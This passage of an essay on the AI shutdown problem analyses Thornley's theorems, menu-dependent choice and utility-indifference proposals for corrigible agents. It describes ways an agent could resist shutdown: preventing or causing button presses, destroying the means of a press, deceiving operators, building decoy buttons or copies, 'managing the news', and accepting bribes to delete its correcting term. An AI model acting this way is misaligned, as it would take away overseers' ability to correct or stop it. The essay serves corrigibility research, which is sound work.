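- it is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩
- so by Transitivity it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩

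The agent would give up all 50 facts at the first step to prevent a press at the second.

For the general version, let T be any trajectory that continues past both an early step and a later one. Let T+ be the same as T except that the agent gets less utility at the early step and more at the later one. Let T− be the same as T except that the agent gets more utility at the early step and less at the later one. If the amounts are right, a patient agent prefers T+ to T and T to T−. Let S match T until the later step, when a press of the shutdown button ends S.

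Completeness implies that the agent prefers T to S, prefers S to T, or is indifferent between them. If it prefers T to S, it also prefers T+ to S, so it would accept a loss early on to avoid the press. If it prefers S to T, it also prefers S to T−, so it would accept a loss to have the press happen. If it is indifferent, both results follow. A more patient agent will give up more early on for the same amount later, so it will make a bigger sacrifice to cause or prevent the press.

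These results concern preferences between trajectories, and the theorem does not show that the agent ever has an action that would lead to T+ instead of S. Thornley writes only that the result suggests the agent is willing to spend resources to prevent or cause a press.

As in the Second Theorem, Option Set Independence requires the agent's preferences to stay the same from one menu to another. The theorem needs this condition because the agent's patience shows in choices between trajectories that both continue or that both end at the same time, while the conclusion concerns a choice between trajectories that end at different times. Without the condition, an agent could be patient on the first kind of menu and treat the button differently on the second.

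Engineers could instead try to make the agent impatient by rewarding it more for facts it discovers early than for facts it discovers late. Thornley thinks this has some promise, but the more impatient the agent is, the less useful it can be. He expects that an agent with no patience at all, which would always maximise utility at the next step, would look to people as if it were flailing about.

He is also sceptical about training the agent to dislike interfering with the button, which would break condition 3 of the First Theorem. Engineers could reward an agent for letting people reach the button and penalise it for blocking them. But the agent might learn to avoid only the methods of interference that came up in training. It could still mislead people, build a decoy button or make copies of itself that ignore the button. Even a general aversion might be too weak if the agent later found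 an opportunity far better than any in training. The Third Theorem makes both worries worse, because a patient agent may be willing to make sacrifices to find new methods or override its own aversion.

### What the three theorems share

| Condition | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transitivity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | No | Yes | Yes |
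| Backward Induction | Yes | No | No |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | Yes | No | No |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Yes | No | No |
| Better Chances | Yes | No | No |
| Pareto Indifference | No | No | Yes |
| Some degree of patience | No | No | Yes |

Only Option Set Independence and Transitivity appear in all three theorems. Thornley thinks engineers could perhaps train a useful agent to violate Transitivity, but he finds it hard to see how this would keep the agent safe to shut down. He sees less hope in giving up Better Chances or Backward Induction. He regards Better Chances as a minimum for sensible action under uncertainty, and without Backward Induction the agent would not think even one step ahead.

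He is more open to giving up Option Set Independence, which he considers along with giving up Completeness after the Third Theorem. He writes that if engineers could train a useful agent to violate either condition in a way that kept it safe to shut down, that would also remove the problem the Third Theorem raises. He doesn't discuss which violations of Option Set Independence would do this, and his only example is Armstrong's utility function with a correcting term. He was himself pursuing the alternative of giving up Completeness.

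### Results for expected utility maximisers

Soares and colleagues assumed that the agent maximises expected utility. This assumption is stronger than a condition like Option Set Independence, so they did not need one. An action's expected utility depends on what happens after it, not on which other actions the agent could have taken. With a fixed utility function, removing an action from the menu therefore leaves the ranking of the others unchanged. Alpha and beta both hold, and a single complete and transitive ranking represents the agent's choices.

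The assumption also allows them to calculate how large the reward for shutting down must be to remove the agent's reason to prevent a press. Let v be the value of the manipulative action if nobody presses, and χ how much worse that is than the default action. Let q be the probability of no press after the default action, and δ how much the manipulation adds to it. The agent favours the manipulation over the default whenever the reward is below

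v − qχ/δ

In the earlier example, v was 9, χ was 1, q was 0.5 and δ was 0.4, which gives 9 − 1.25 = 7.75. Thornley's conditions do not allow a calculation like this for the First Theorem, because an agent can meet them without having numerical scores for lotteries.

Thornley's First Theorem covers more agents than the theorems of Soares and colleagues. An agent with preferential gaps does not maximise expected utility, so the theorems of Soares and colleagues do not apply to it. But if such an agent meets the six conditions and prefers U to P in a given state, the First Theorem implies that it will choose Prevent.

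The conclusions differ too. Soares and colleagues compare one manipulative action with one default action. When the manipulation has the higher expected utility, the agent will not take the default, but it might take some third action that is better than both. Thornley gives the agent exactly three actions and proves which one it takes.

Soares and colleagues wondered whether a solution would mean abandoning utility maximisation altogether, though they did not know what could replace it. Menu-dependent choice is one way to abandon it, and it falls outside the scope of both their theorems and Thornley's.

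### An agent that breaks the condition

Read literally, Thornley's theorems imply nothing about an agent that violates Option Set Independence. They leave open whether it will interfere with its button.

As Thornley puts it, engineers can be no more confident that an agent won't manipulate its button than they are that it violates at least one of the conditions. If they think there is a 20 per cent chance that it violates one, they should think there is at most a 20 per cent chance that it will leave the button alone. But this is only an upper limit. If they are certain that the agent violates Option Set Independence, the limit rises to 100 per cent, which is compatible with any level of confidence that it will leave the button alone.

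An agent can violate Option Set Independence and still be dangerous. The condition covers every pair of lotteries and every menu, so a single exception violates it. Suppose the fact-finding agent prefers one database to another, but reverses this preference whenever a third database is available. It has no other quirks, and it chooses Prevent in every shutdown-influencing state. The theorems do not apply to this agent, but its quirk about databases does not stop it from interfering with the button.

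Even a violation that involves the button may not make an agent leave it alone. The agent described earlier chooses Leave when the only alternative is Prevent, but chooses Prevent when it can also cause a press. A shutdown-influencing state always includes all three actions, so this agent is shutdown-averse in every such state. Someone who had tested it only with Leave and Prevent would have thought it safe. Another agent could do the opposite, choosing Prevent when the only alternative is Leave, and Leave when all three actions are available. Both agents violate Option Set Independence, and the theorems don't distinguish the one that will leave the button alone from the one that won't.

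## The theorems restated for choices alone

Thornley's theorems, as he states them, don't cover an agent that violates Option Set Independence. But an observer could still try to infer preferences from the agent's behaviour. If any preferences that fit that behaviour had to meet the theorems' other conditions, the theorems' conclusions would still apply to the agent despite the violation.

### What an agent will pay for

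In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues from an agent's behaviour, specifically what it will spend resources on. The agent should never spend resources to get its shutdown button pressed or to keep it unpressed. But it should spend resources to get better outcomes while the state of the button stays the same, because otherwise it would be useless.

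Let A1 and A2 be outcomes in which nobody presses the button, with A2 better than A1, and let B be an outcome in which somebody does. The agent pays to move from A1 to A2, but it doesn't pay to move from A1 or A2 to B, or from B to either of them. If its preferences were complete, it would have to be indifferent between A1 and B and between A2 and B, and so also between A1 and A2. But it can't be indifferent between A1 and A2, because it pays to move from one to the other. Wentworth concludes that any preferences consistent with this behaviour must be incomplete.

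This works only if the payments are small. Suppose an agent with complete preferences gives A1 a score of 10 and A2 a score of 14, and each switch requires a payment worth 1 point. The agent refuses to switch in either direction between A1 and B only if B scores between 9 and 11, and between A2 and B only if B scores between 13 and 15. No score for B meets both requirements. If A2 scored only 11.5, the agent would still pay to switch from A1 to A2, but any score for B from 10.5 to 11 would meet both. Wentworth allows for this by supposing that the offers involve enough different outcomes. In a long enough series of improvements, two of the outcomes will be too far apart for any single score for B to work.

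Thornley agreed with the argument and said that he had tried to make a similar point with his Second Theorem. The two then discussed whether an agent could avoid trouble by following an unusual decision rule. Wentworth answered that an observer can model any agent as if it followed some assumed rule, D, and infer preferences from its actions. If the agent treats the button as people want, the preferences inferred under D will be incomplete, whatever rule, D′, the agent really follows. Thornley replied that D could be the rule that an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it will spend at least a small amount of resources to make X more likely and Y less likely.

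This is a good argument against anyone who hopes to escape the theorems just by changing the agent's internal workings. It also applies, up to a point, to an agent that fails alpha, because such an agent still pays for some things and not for others. But D gives a single preference relation only if the agent's willingness to pay for X over Y is the same whatever else is available. If it isn't, an observer who applies D to each menu will get a separate relation for each one.

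Wentworth takes his comparisons from separate offers (A1 or A2, A1 or B, A2 or B) and joins them by transitivity. As in the Second Theorem, that step can fail if the agent's preferences change with the menu. An agent without gaps could respond to each offer as he describes, and only a menu with all three outcomes would reveal the difference. Wentworth mentions agents that violate transitivity but sets them aside as "much wilder territory", and he doesn't discuss menu-dependence.

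He also suspects that a capable agent with gaps in its preferences would find a way round them. In an example from the comments on the essay, an agent expects A2 with a probability of 10 per cent, A1 with 40 per cent and B with 50 per cent. It could commit to causing a press in some of the cases where it would have got A1, so that it gets B, and to preventing one in some of the cases where it would have got B, so that it gets A2. With the right proportions, the probabilities become 40 per cent for A2, 10 per cent for A1 and 50 per cent for B. The overall chance of a press is unchanged, but the agent has manipulated the button in both directions. This is called trammelling, a name Wentworth credits to Sami Petersen, whose proposal for agents with incomplete preferences had started the discussion.

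Thornley replied that trammelling can turn gaps into preferences but can't reverse preferences that the agent already has. He plans to train agents to strictly prefer not resisting shutdown to resisting it when resisting means giving something up. Another commenter objected that the agent might be able to resist without giving anything up, for example if it has idle moments, or if lying to its operators takes less effort than gathering true data. Menu-dependent agents raise a further problem, because Thornley's reply relies on a preference against resisting that holds from one choice to the next. A menu-dependent agent that prefers not to resist when it has two options may prefer to resist when it has three, even without trammelling.

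### Preference as reliable choice

Wentworth and Thornley also approach the lack of a preference differently. Wentworth rejects some people's view that it means the agent picks at random, because the button depends on the agent not giving up either option to get the other. Thornley tries to connect the two ideas in his reply. He expects artificial agents to share several habits with people: they reliably choose what they prefer, they pick arbitrarily when they have no preference, and they give up at least a little to move towards what they prefer. If so, engineers could train an agent to pick at random between trajectories of different lengths, and it would also tend not to give up anything to change the length.

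He calls this a hypothesis, and it could be false. An agent picks at random from one menu and rejects an option that comes with a cost on another, but its choices from the two menus are logically independent.

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, makes random choice part of the definition:

- An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would reliably choose X when X and Y are its only options.
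- An agent lacks a preference between X and Y if and only if it would choose between them at random.

He uses "preference" as a technical term for this behaviour, and does not claim that preference in the ordinary sense is only this behaviour. He argues that only the agent's behaviour matters for shutdown.

By this definition, an agent that always makes the same choice from a given pair has a preference between the two options. Ordinary training can produce such agents, since the environments common in reinforcement learning always have a best policy that involves no randomness. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, therefore train agents with a reward function that penalises them for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, aiming for choices that spread evenly over the available lengths. Thornley's definition requires only some randomness,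 so an agent that takes the long trajectory 99 times in 100 lacks a preference just as much as an agent that takes it half the time.

The 2025 definition mentions only pairs, so preferences in this sense can't change when other options appear, and Option Set Independence holds automatically. But the theorems still don't apply to menu-dependent agents, because a different assumption now fails. Thornley assumed in 2024 that an agent reliably avoids an action if it strictly prefers another available one. The agent that chooses only x from {x, y} and only y from {x, y, z} violates this assumption, because it prefers x to y by the 2025 definition but chooses y from a menu that includes x.

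If preferences are defined as choices from pairs, Thornley's 2024 assumption is that an agent that never chooses an option from a pair also never chooses it from a larger menu containing that pair. This is a special case of alpha. The 2025 paper makes the assumption part of an explicit condition called Maximality. An agent that meets this condition never chooses an option if it prefers another available one, and it chooses at random among the remaining options. So changing the definition of preference doesn't remove the need for an assumption about how choices from pairs relate to choices from larger menus.

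In Thornley's example of incomplete preferences, he chooses between two flavours of ice cream at a time. On Monday he picks at random between pistachio and mint. On Tuesday he picks at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips. On Wednesday he reliably picks mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. A choice version of the Second Theorem also has to cover the menu with all three flavours.

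### The Second Theorem

The choice versions below are derived from Thornley's proofs and have not been published. An option is choosable from a menu if there is some chance that the agent takes it.

Let s1 be a short trajectory, s2 a better short trajectory and l a long one. Suppose that the agent chooses as follows:

- from {s1, s2}, only s2
- from {s1, l}, either option
- from {s2, l}, either option

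The agent is useful enough to take the better of two short trajectories, and it lacks a preference between the long trajectory and each short one. If alpha and beta both hold, there is nothing it can choose from {s1, s2, l}:

1. By alpha, s1 is not choosable from all three, because it is not choosable from {s1, s2}.
2. Both s1 and l are choosable from {s1, l}, so by beta either both or neither are choosable from all three. Since s1 is not, l is not.
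3. Both s2 and l are choosable from {s2, l}, so by beta either both or neither are choosable from all three. Since l is not, s2 is not.

But a choice function always gives the agent at least one option to choose, so no agent that satisfies alpha and beta can make all three of the choices from pairs.

An agent that does make them must choose something when all three trajectories are available. There are seven possibilities. Four of them satisfy at least one of the conditions:

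| Choosable from {s1, s2, l} | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| s2 or l | Holds | Fails | Holds |
| only s2 | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| only l | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| s1, s2 or l | Fails | Holds | Holds |

In the other three, s1 is choosable and at least one of s2 and l is not. All three conditions then fail.

In the top row, only beta fails. Alpha and gamma hold, so a preference relation represents the agent's choices. The agent strictly prefers s2 to s1 and has a gap between l and each of them. It treats the three flavours this way if it picks at random between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips and never takes plain mint. Gaps are therefore enough for an agent to escape the Second Theorem, even when a preference relation represents its choices.

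In the bottom row, the agent gives up alpha and keeps beta. It must then be willing to take s1 when s2 is available, even though it would never take s1 if these were its only options. In the fact-finding example, it might discover three facts in a short run when it could have discovered five in a run of the same length, just because a long run was also available. An agent with gaps avoids the contradiction without becoming less useful in this way, so the Second Theorem gives engineers no reason to want an agent that fails alpha.

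In the second and third rows of the table, no preference relation represents the choices, because gamma fails. The agent still never takes s1 when s2 is available. But the presence of s1 affects how it chooses between s2 and l, either of which it would take if they were its only options. If only l is choosable when all three are available, adding s1, the inferior short trajectory, makes the agent reliably take the long one.

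Thornley's theorem also implies that if an agent lacks a preference between X and Y and prefers X+ to X, it prefers X+ to Y. To derive the corresponding result for choices, suppose that both X and Y are choosable from {X, Y}, and only X+ is choosable from {X, X+}. By alpha, X is not choosable from {X, Y, X+}, so by beta Y is not either. Only X+ is therefore choosable from all three, and by alpha it is also choosable from {Y, X+}. If Y were choosable from that pair too, beta would require both or neither to be choosable from all three, but only X+ is. So the agent chooses only X+ from {Y, X+}. A similar argument covers options worse than X, and swapping X and Y gives the other two parts of the theorem.

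Thornley's count for the fact-finding agent therefore also applies to choices. If alpha and beta hold, the agent can be willing to choose either trajectory in at most 6 of the 36 short-long pairs.

Alpha and beta replace Transitivity and Completeness. Beta has much of the effect that Completeness had, because it requires the agent to treat two options as if it were indifferent between them whenever both are choosable from the pair.

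If alpha and beta both hold for every finite menu, they guarantee a complete and transitive ranking. The derivation from s1, s2 and l needs them only for the three pairs and the set of all three options. A researcher could offer an agent these four menus and see which condition fails. The options needn't be whole trajectories, because the argument works for any three lotteries with the same pattern of choices.

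The Third Theorem also carries over with alpha and beta. T+ gives up some utility early for more later, compared with T, and S is the same as T until a press ends it. Suppose the agent chooses only T+ from {T+, T} and only T from {T, S}. By alpha, neither T nor S is choosable from all three, so T+ is the only choosable option. By alpha again, T+ is choosable from {T+, S}. If S were choosable from that pair too, beta would require both or neither to be choosable from all three, but only T+ is. So the agent reliably accepts the early loss to avoid the press. The other cases in Thornley's proof work the same way. Without beta, the agent might choose either T+ or S, even if alpha and gamma both held.

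### The First Theorem

The final step of the First Theorem starts with an agent that chooses only Prevent from {Prevent, Leave} and from {Prevent, Cause}. If Leave were choosable from all three actions, alpha would make it choosable from {Prevent, Leave}, and it isn't. The same reasoning rules out Cause. Only Prevent is left, so the agent is shutdown-averse. This step does not use beta or gamma.

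Getting to those two choices from pairs takes more work. Thornley starts from a preference for running on (U) over shutting down (P), and he uses Better Chances, indifference and Transitivity to reach a preference for Prevent. Alpha, beta and gamma can't replace Better Chances, because they only relate menus that have options in common. A choice between U and P and a choice between two mixtures of U and P have none. Better Chances therefore needs a choice version of its own:

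**Better Chances for pairs.** For any probabilities p > q, the agent chooses only X from {X, Y} if and only if it chooses only the first lottery from {pX + (1 − p)Y, qX + (1 − q)Y}.

Thornley's proof also replaces lotteries with near-identical ones that differ only in which action the agent took. In the original proof this depends on indifference, which choices from a pair can't tell apart from a gap. One could assume beta, which would make the replacement valid. Beta would exclude agents with gaps, though, and Thornley's First Theorem covers them. It is better to assume directly that the replacement makes no difference:

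**Swapping.** If two lotteries differ only in the agent's actions in shutdown-influencing states, replacing one with the other in a pair does not change which positions in the pair are choosable.

As before, the chance of a press is 10 per cent after Prevent, 50 per cent after Leave and 90 per cent after Cause. Let U and P be the unpressed and pressed lotteries that follow Leave. Suppose the agent would choose only U from {U, P}.

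1. By Better Chances for pairs, it chooses only 0.9U + 0.1P from {0.9U + 0.1P, 0.5U + 0.5P}. The lottery it chooses is the hybrid from Thornley's proof, and the other is the Leave lottery.
2. By Swapping, it would make the same choice with the Prevent lottery in place of the hybrid. So it chooses only Prevent from {Prevent, Leave}.
3. By Better Chances for pairs, it chooses only 0.9U + 0.1P from {0.9U + 0.1P, 0.1U + 0.9P}. Swapping replaces these with the Prevent and Cause lotteries, so it chooses only Prevent from {Prevent, Cause}.
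4. By alpha, it chooses only Prevent from {Prevent, Leave, Cause}.

The derivation keeps Thornley's Backward Induction condition. If the agent would choose only P from {U, P}, the same argument leads to Cause.

Swapping is the condition that an agent averse to interfering would violate. Such an agent might choose the hybrid over the Leave lottery, because it would like a press to be less likely, and still refuse Prevent, because it would have to make the press less likely itself. The derivation would then stop at step 2. Thorstad doubts that an agent that respects human wishes would be indifferent to interfering, and this is a reason to doubt Swapping but not alpha.

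#### What happens without alpha

Steps 1 to 3 only concern choices from pairs of actions. Without further conditions, they don't restrict what an agent chooses when all three actions are available. Any of the seven non-empty subsets of {Prevent, Leave, Cause} could be the set of choosable actions, including the one that contains only Leave.

Gamma reduces the seven possibilities to four. Prevent is choosable from both pairs that contain it, so gamma makes it choosable from the set of all three actions. In three of the four possibilities, however, Leave or Cause is choosable as well. An agent that satisfies gamma but not alpha might therefore prevent a press, but it need not do so reliably. Beta makes no difference, because only one action is choosable from each pair. Alpha by itself reduces the seven possibilities to one.

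So an agent can lack a preference relation and still fall under the First Theorem. The agent with two rival rankings fails gamma but satisfies alpha, so if an agent like this chose only Prevent in both pairs, it would also choose only Prevent from all three actions. Step 4 fails only if alpha fails for these particular actions.

Like the original proof, this one needs Better Chances to give a strict result. Thorstad states it with weak preference: if X is at least as good as Y, then a lottery with more chance of X is at least as good as one with less. In terms of choices, this would show only that Prevent is choosable from each pair. Gamma would then make Prevent choosable from all three actions, but Alpha could not rule out Leave or Cause.

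| Theorem | Step | Choice condition | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | From choosing U over P to choosing the hybrid over the Leave lottery | Better Chances for pairs | A liking for U need not affect choices between mixtures |
| First | From the hybrid to Prevent | Swapping | The agent may refuse to interfere itself |
| First | From pairs to all three actions | Alpha | Any of the three actions may be choosable |
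| Second | s1 is not choosable from {s1, s2, l} | Alpha | The agent may take the worse short trajectory |
| Second | Nor is l, and so nor is s2 | Beta | Both s2 and l may be choosable, as with gaps |
| Third | From choosing T+ over T, and T over S, to choosing T+ over S | Alpha and beta | The agent may not give up anything to avoid a press |

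## Agents whose treatment of the button depends on the menu

If alpha fails, an agent can choose Prevent over Leave, choose Prevent over Cause, and still choose only Leave when all three actions are available. It would then leave the button alone where the First Theorem predicts interference. Whether this makes it safe depends on what it does when the menu changes.

### The agent that takes the middle option

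A simple rule produces this pattern. The agent ranks its available actions by the probability that the button is pressed. When it has three actions, it takes the middle one, and when it has two, it takes the one with the lower probability.

| Menu, with the probability of a press | Choice |
|---|---|
| Prevent (0.1), Leave (0.5), Cause (0.9) | Leave |
| Prevent (0.1), Leave (0.5) | Prevent |
| Prevent (0.1), Cause (0.9) | Prevent |
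| Leave (0.5), Cause (0.9) | Leave |
| Strong Prevent (0.01), Prevent (0.1), Leave (0.5) | Prevent |

No preference relation represents these choices. The first two rows violate alpha, because Leave is choosable from all three actions but not from Prevent and Leave alone. The choices also violate gamma, because Prevent is choosable from both pairs that contain it but not from all three actions.

The agent satisfies every other condition of the choice version of the First Theorem. When it has two options, it considers only the probability of a press, so it chooses running on over shutting down and, as Better Chances for pairs requires, whichever mixture makes running on more likely. It also satisfies Swapping, because it ignores which action it took. Only the failure of alpha keeps it from being shutdown-averse, and this holds in every shutdown-influencing state, because Thornley defines those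 states so that Leave always has the middle probability.

Real situations need not have that form. Engineers who don't want the agent to press its own button might lock the button away. That removes Cause, and the agent responds by preventing a press. In the last row of the table, the agent has lost Cause but gained a stronger method of prevention. Prevent is now the middle option, so the agent takes it.

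To extend the rule to longer menus, suppose the agent takes the middle option, or the lower of the two middle ones when the number of options is even. It then leaves the button alone only if it has as many ways to cause a press as to prevent one, or exactly one more way to cause a press. If it discovers a second way to prevent a press and still has only one way to cause one, it interferes. Engineers could keep giving it ways to cause a press, but to match the numbers they would have to know every method of prevention the agent had found. If they knew that, they could try to block those methods directly.

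The agent might also change its own menu. Suppose that one step earlier it can destroy its only means of causing a press, without giving up anything else. It predicts that it will choose Leave if it keeps the means and Prevent if it destroys them, so its earlier choice is between a 50 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of a press. When it has only two options, it picks the one with the lower probability, so it destroys the means and then prevents the press. Anyone else who wanted the agent to keep running could get the same result by destroying the means for it.

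To withstand every change of this kind, an agent with a different menu-dependent rule would have to choose only Leave from every menu that contains it. But a preference relation with Leave at the top represents those choices, so this kind of restraint doesn't need a failure of alpha. Such an agent would escape the First Theorem by violating Better Chances for pairs or, if it is averse to interfering, by violating Swapping.

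### Utility indifference

The correcting term that Thornley mentions comes from the proposal in Armstrong's *Utility indifference* (2010). Armstrong imagined an AI system that people can blow up if it turns against them. The system has a reason to seize the detonator first, but if it valued being blown up exactly as much as defecting successfully, seizing the detonator would only complicate its plan.

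Armstrong wanted to avoid working out what defection is worth to the system, so he proposed a correction that makes the two values equal automatically. The correction compares possible worlds that share a history up to some event, such as the explosion. It adjusts the utility of each world in which the event happens by subtracting the average utility of all such worlds and adding the average utility of the worlds in which the event doesn't happen.

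Soares and colleagues adapted this to the shutdown button. Let N be the agent's utility function for its task and S a utility function that rewards shutting down. If nobody presses the button, the agent's utility is N. If somebody does, it is S + f(a), where a is the agent's first action and

f(a) = E[N | no press, a] − E[S | press, a]

The first part compensates the agent for what it would have achieved without the press. The second part cancels what the agent expects to get from S. The pressed and unpressed cases then have the same expected utility, E[N | no press, a].

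In the earlier example, the default action earned 10 points if nobody pressed the button, and talking the programmers out of pressing it earned 9. Suppose shutting down is worth 2 points under S.

- After the default action, f is 10 − 2 = 8, so a press is worth 2 + 8 = 10.
- After talking them out of it, f is 9 − 2 = 7, so a press is worth 2 + 7 = 9.

The default action is worth 10 and the manipulation 9, however likely a press is. More generally, Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't give up any task utility to change the chance of a press. It chooses its first action as an ordinary N-maximiser would if it believed that nobody would press the button.

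The formula is undefined if the agent becomes certain that a press will happen, because the average over worlds without a press is then zero divided by zero. Partly for this reason, Armstrong preferred to tie the correction to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. The probability of a button press may change, because people press the button when they are worried.

### Menu or earlier action?

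Thornley writes that agents with such a correcting term would violate Option Set Independence. But in the formula, f depends on the first action the agent takes, not on the other first actions it could have taken. Because the first action is part of the trajectory, the formula gives an ordinary utility function over trajectories when everything else is held fixed. In the example, a press after the default action is worth 10 whether or not the agent could have talked to the programmers instead.

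The menu affects the first part of f, because what the agent expects to achieve without a press depends on what it will be able to do later. Suppose the fact-finding agent can visit a library or stay at home. The chance of a press is one half either way, and shutting down is worth 0 under S. If nobody presses the button, staying at home yields 20 facts and the library's small collection yields 10. On some days the library also opens a large collection, which yields 40.

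On a day when only the small collection is open, f for the library visit is 10. When the large one is open too, f is 40. So the agent values the same trajectory, in which it goes to the library and someone shuts it down, at 10 on the first day and at 40 on the second. If the options are whole plans, their values are:

| Plan | Only the small collection is open | Both are open |
|---|---|---|
| Library, small collection | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 |
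| Home | 20 | 20 |
| Library, large collection | Not available | 40 |

On the first day, the agent prefers staying at home to reading the small collection, and on the second day it has the opposite preference. Each plan leads to the same lottery on both days, so this violates Option Set Independence. Thornley's remark is right if a menu is a set of plans. If a menu is instead a set of first actions, and what follows each of them is fixed, the value of a press depends only on the earlier action.

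The agent's choices don't show the dependence under either interpretation. It stays at home on the first day and reads the large collection on the second. In general, it chooses the plan with the highest expected task utility given no press, and that utility doesn't depend on which other plans are available. Alpha and beta therefore hold, and one ranking represents the choices: large collection, home, small collection. The reversal affects only plans that lose to a third one. If preferences are choices from pairs, as Thornley defined them in 2025, no reversal occurs.

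Soares and colleagues also give a simpler rule, which depends more directly on the menu of first actions. It sets the reward for shutting down equal to the most that any available first action could achieve without a press. Suppose the default action earns 10 points if the button isn't pressed and has a 50 per cent chance of a press, while a second action invites a press, with 9 points and a 90 per cent chance. The reward is 10, so the default action is worth 10 and inviting a press is worth 9.9. If a third action that earns 14 points is added, the reward rises to 14, the default action is worth 12, and inviting a press is worth 13.5. The agent now prefers the second action to the first, but it takes the third, which is worth 14. As long as no action makes a press certain, the agent always takes the action that is best for its task.

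A LessWrong page that is also called *utility indifference* describes a related version in which the correction is the difference between two maximums over the agent's available actions. It reports that people now consider this version flawed, and advises against ever putting a minus sign in front of a utility function.

Agents with a correcting term avoid interference because, after any given action, they are indifferent between continuing to run and shutting down, so even the slightest disadvantage to interfering makes them choose Leave. They don't avoid it by choosing inconsistently, so their good behaviour is no evidence that failing alpha would make an agent safer.

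### Where utility indifference fails

Indifference to a press also removes the agent's reasons to keep the button useful. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that writes control software for heavy machinery on a building site. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when someone presses the button. Suppose this extra work lowers the value of the project from 100 to 99. If the agent skips this work and someone presses the button, the machines keep running, an outcome to which S assigns −1,000.

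| | Value without a press | S after a press | f | Value with a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines halt | 99 | 0 | 99 | 99 |
| Machines carry on | 100 | −1,000 | 1,100 | 100 |

The correcting term fully compensates the agent for the disaster, so the agent has no incentive to prevent it. Nor does it have an incentive to make its successors respond to the button, to repair the button if it breaks, or to leave it intact when its parts would be useful elsewhere.

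Thorstad treats repairing and preserving safety measures as separate from the shutdown problem. That division is reasonable, but operators don't get the shutdown they wanted if they press the button and the machines keep running.

A second failure is that the agent may interfere with when the button is pressed. Suppose a coin toss will give the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[N | no press] is 10. The correcting term makes a press worth 10 as well, so the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. By the same logic, the agent would remove a mechanism that pressed the button after heads. It might also want to change operators who tend to shut it down when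 things go well by its own standards. Armstrong's quantum measurement would prevent this, because the agent couldn't make the result depend on the coin.

Soares and colleagues thought that some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix the second failure. They considered the first harder to fix because the method depends on compensating the agent for whatever it loses in a shutdown. They write that Armstrong's own version avoids the first failure but leads agents to act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

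*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines another implementation, a naive one in which the reward for shutting down equals the reward the agent would expect once it has reached a state where someone can press the button. The agent may still have an incentive to avoid such states, or to become an agent without a button. The paper suggests basing the reward for shutting down on what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

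### Attempts at repair

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies the correction when an agent moves from one reward function to another. In its example, a robot gives wristbands to concert-goers who look old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If the robot maximises the sum of the rewards for both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband, because this earns 0.99 points per person, compared with about 0.5 for giving them only to people who look old enough. The correction cancels what the robot expects to earn from serving drinks, so it no longer gains from giving out extra wristbands.

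They admit that this correction "isn't stable", because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose. Their remedy is to cancel slightly less than all of the later reward. On the building site, cancelling only 99 per cent of S would leave the agent with 1 per cent of the disaster, a loss of 10 points. If its machines carried on, a press would then be worth 90 to it instead of 100. With a 50 per cent chance of a press, skipping the safe halt is worth 95 and including it is worth 99, so the agent now includes it. But an agent whose machines already ignore the button is no longer indifferent to a press and prefers not to have one, which is the kind of preference that the First Theorem starts from.

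Armstrong and O'Rourke also offer counterfactual methods. One makes the robot's reward depend on whether a customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot can't influence that, so it has no reason to hand out extra wristbands. They note that this method doesn't help when people want an event to give them real control over the agent, as a shutdown button should. Another method counts only the customers whose ID a human has checked at random. The reward then still depends on what people actually do, but the method needs suitable events that the agent cannot influence.

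Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, claims to meet all the requirements that Soares and colleagues set, including the one about successors. He attributes their negative result partly to a model that places the agent's reward function outside the world, where nothing can damage it and the agent never needs to protect it. He puts the function inside the world, where the agent can alter it, and shows that the agent then has a reason to preserve it, including its correcting term.

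Holtman's simulated agent runs a car factory, and people will press a button when they want it to stop making petrol cars. Without the correcting term, the agent uses part of its capacity to lobby for a delay. With the term, it doesn't lobby at any level of lobbying power he tried, but it can be bribed to delete the term. When a visitor offered it free petrol cars to do so, it refused four and accepted six. A large penalty for changing the reward function raised the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars, but Holtman warns that too high a penalty would make the agent devote too many resources to protecting itself and make it easier to threaten.

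Holtman also varied how tampering with the button affected production. The agent neither pressed nor disabled the button if doing so reduced one step's output by 1 per cent. It was indifferent if tampering had no effect on output, and it pressed or disabled the button if tampering raised output by 1 per cent. Holtman thinks engineers can usually ensure that tampering reduces output. Yet *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) still lists dismantling the button for parts and building sub-agents without one among the remaining concerns. He adds that extra safety layers can reduce some of these risks, but others are much harder to deal with.

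More recent proposals drop the balancing. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats shutdown as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the task, whereas the correcting term links the two. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) puts several utility functions in order of priority, with the ordinary task last. The agent pursues its task only by means that leave the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. On the building site, machines that carry on would presumably lower that chance, so no gain on the project could justify them. The paper proves its main theorem for a single step. This order of priorities is a complete ranking, so it too involves no menu-dependence.

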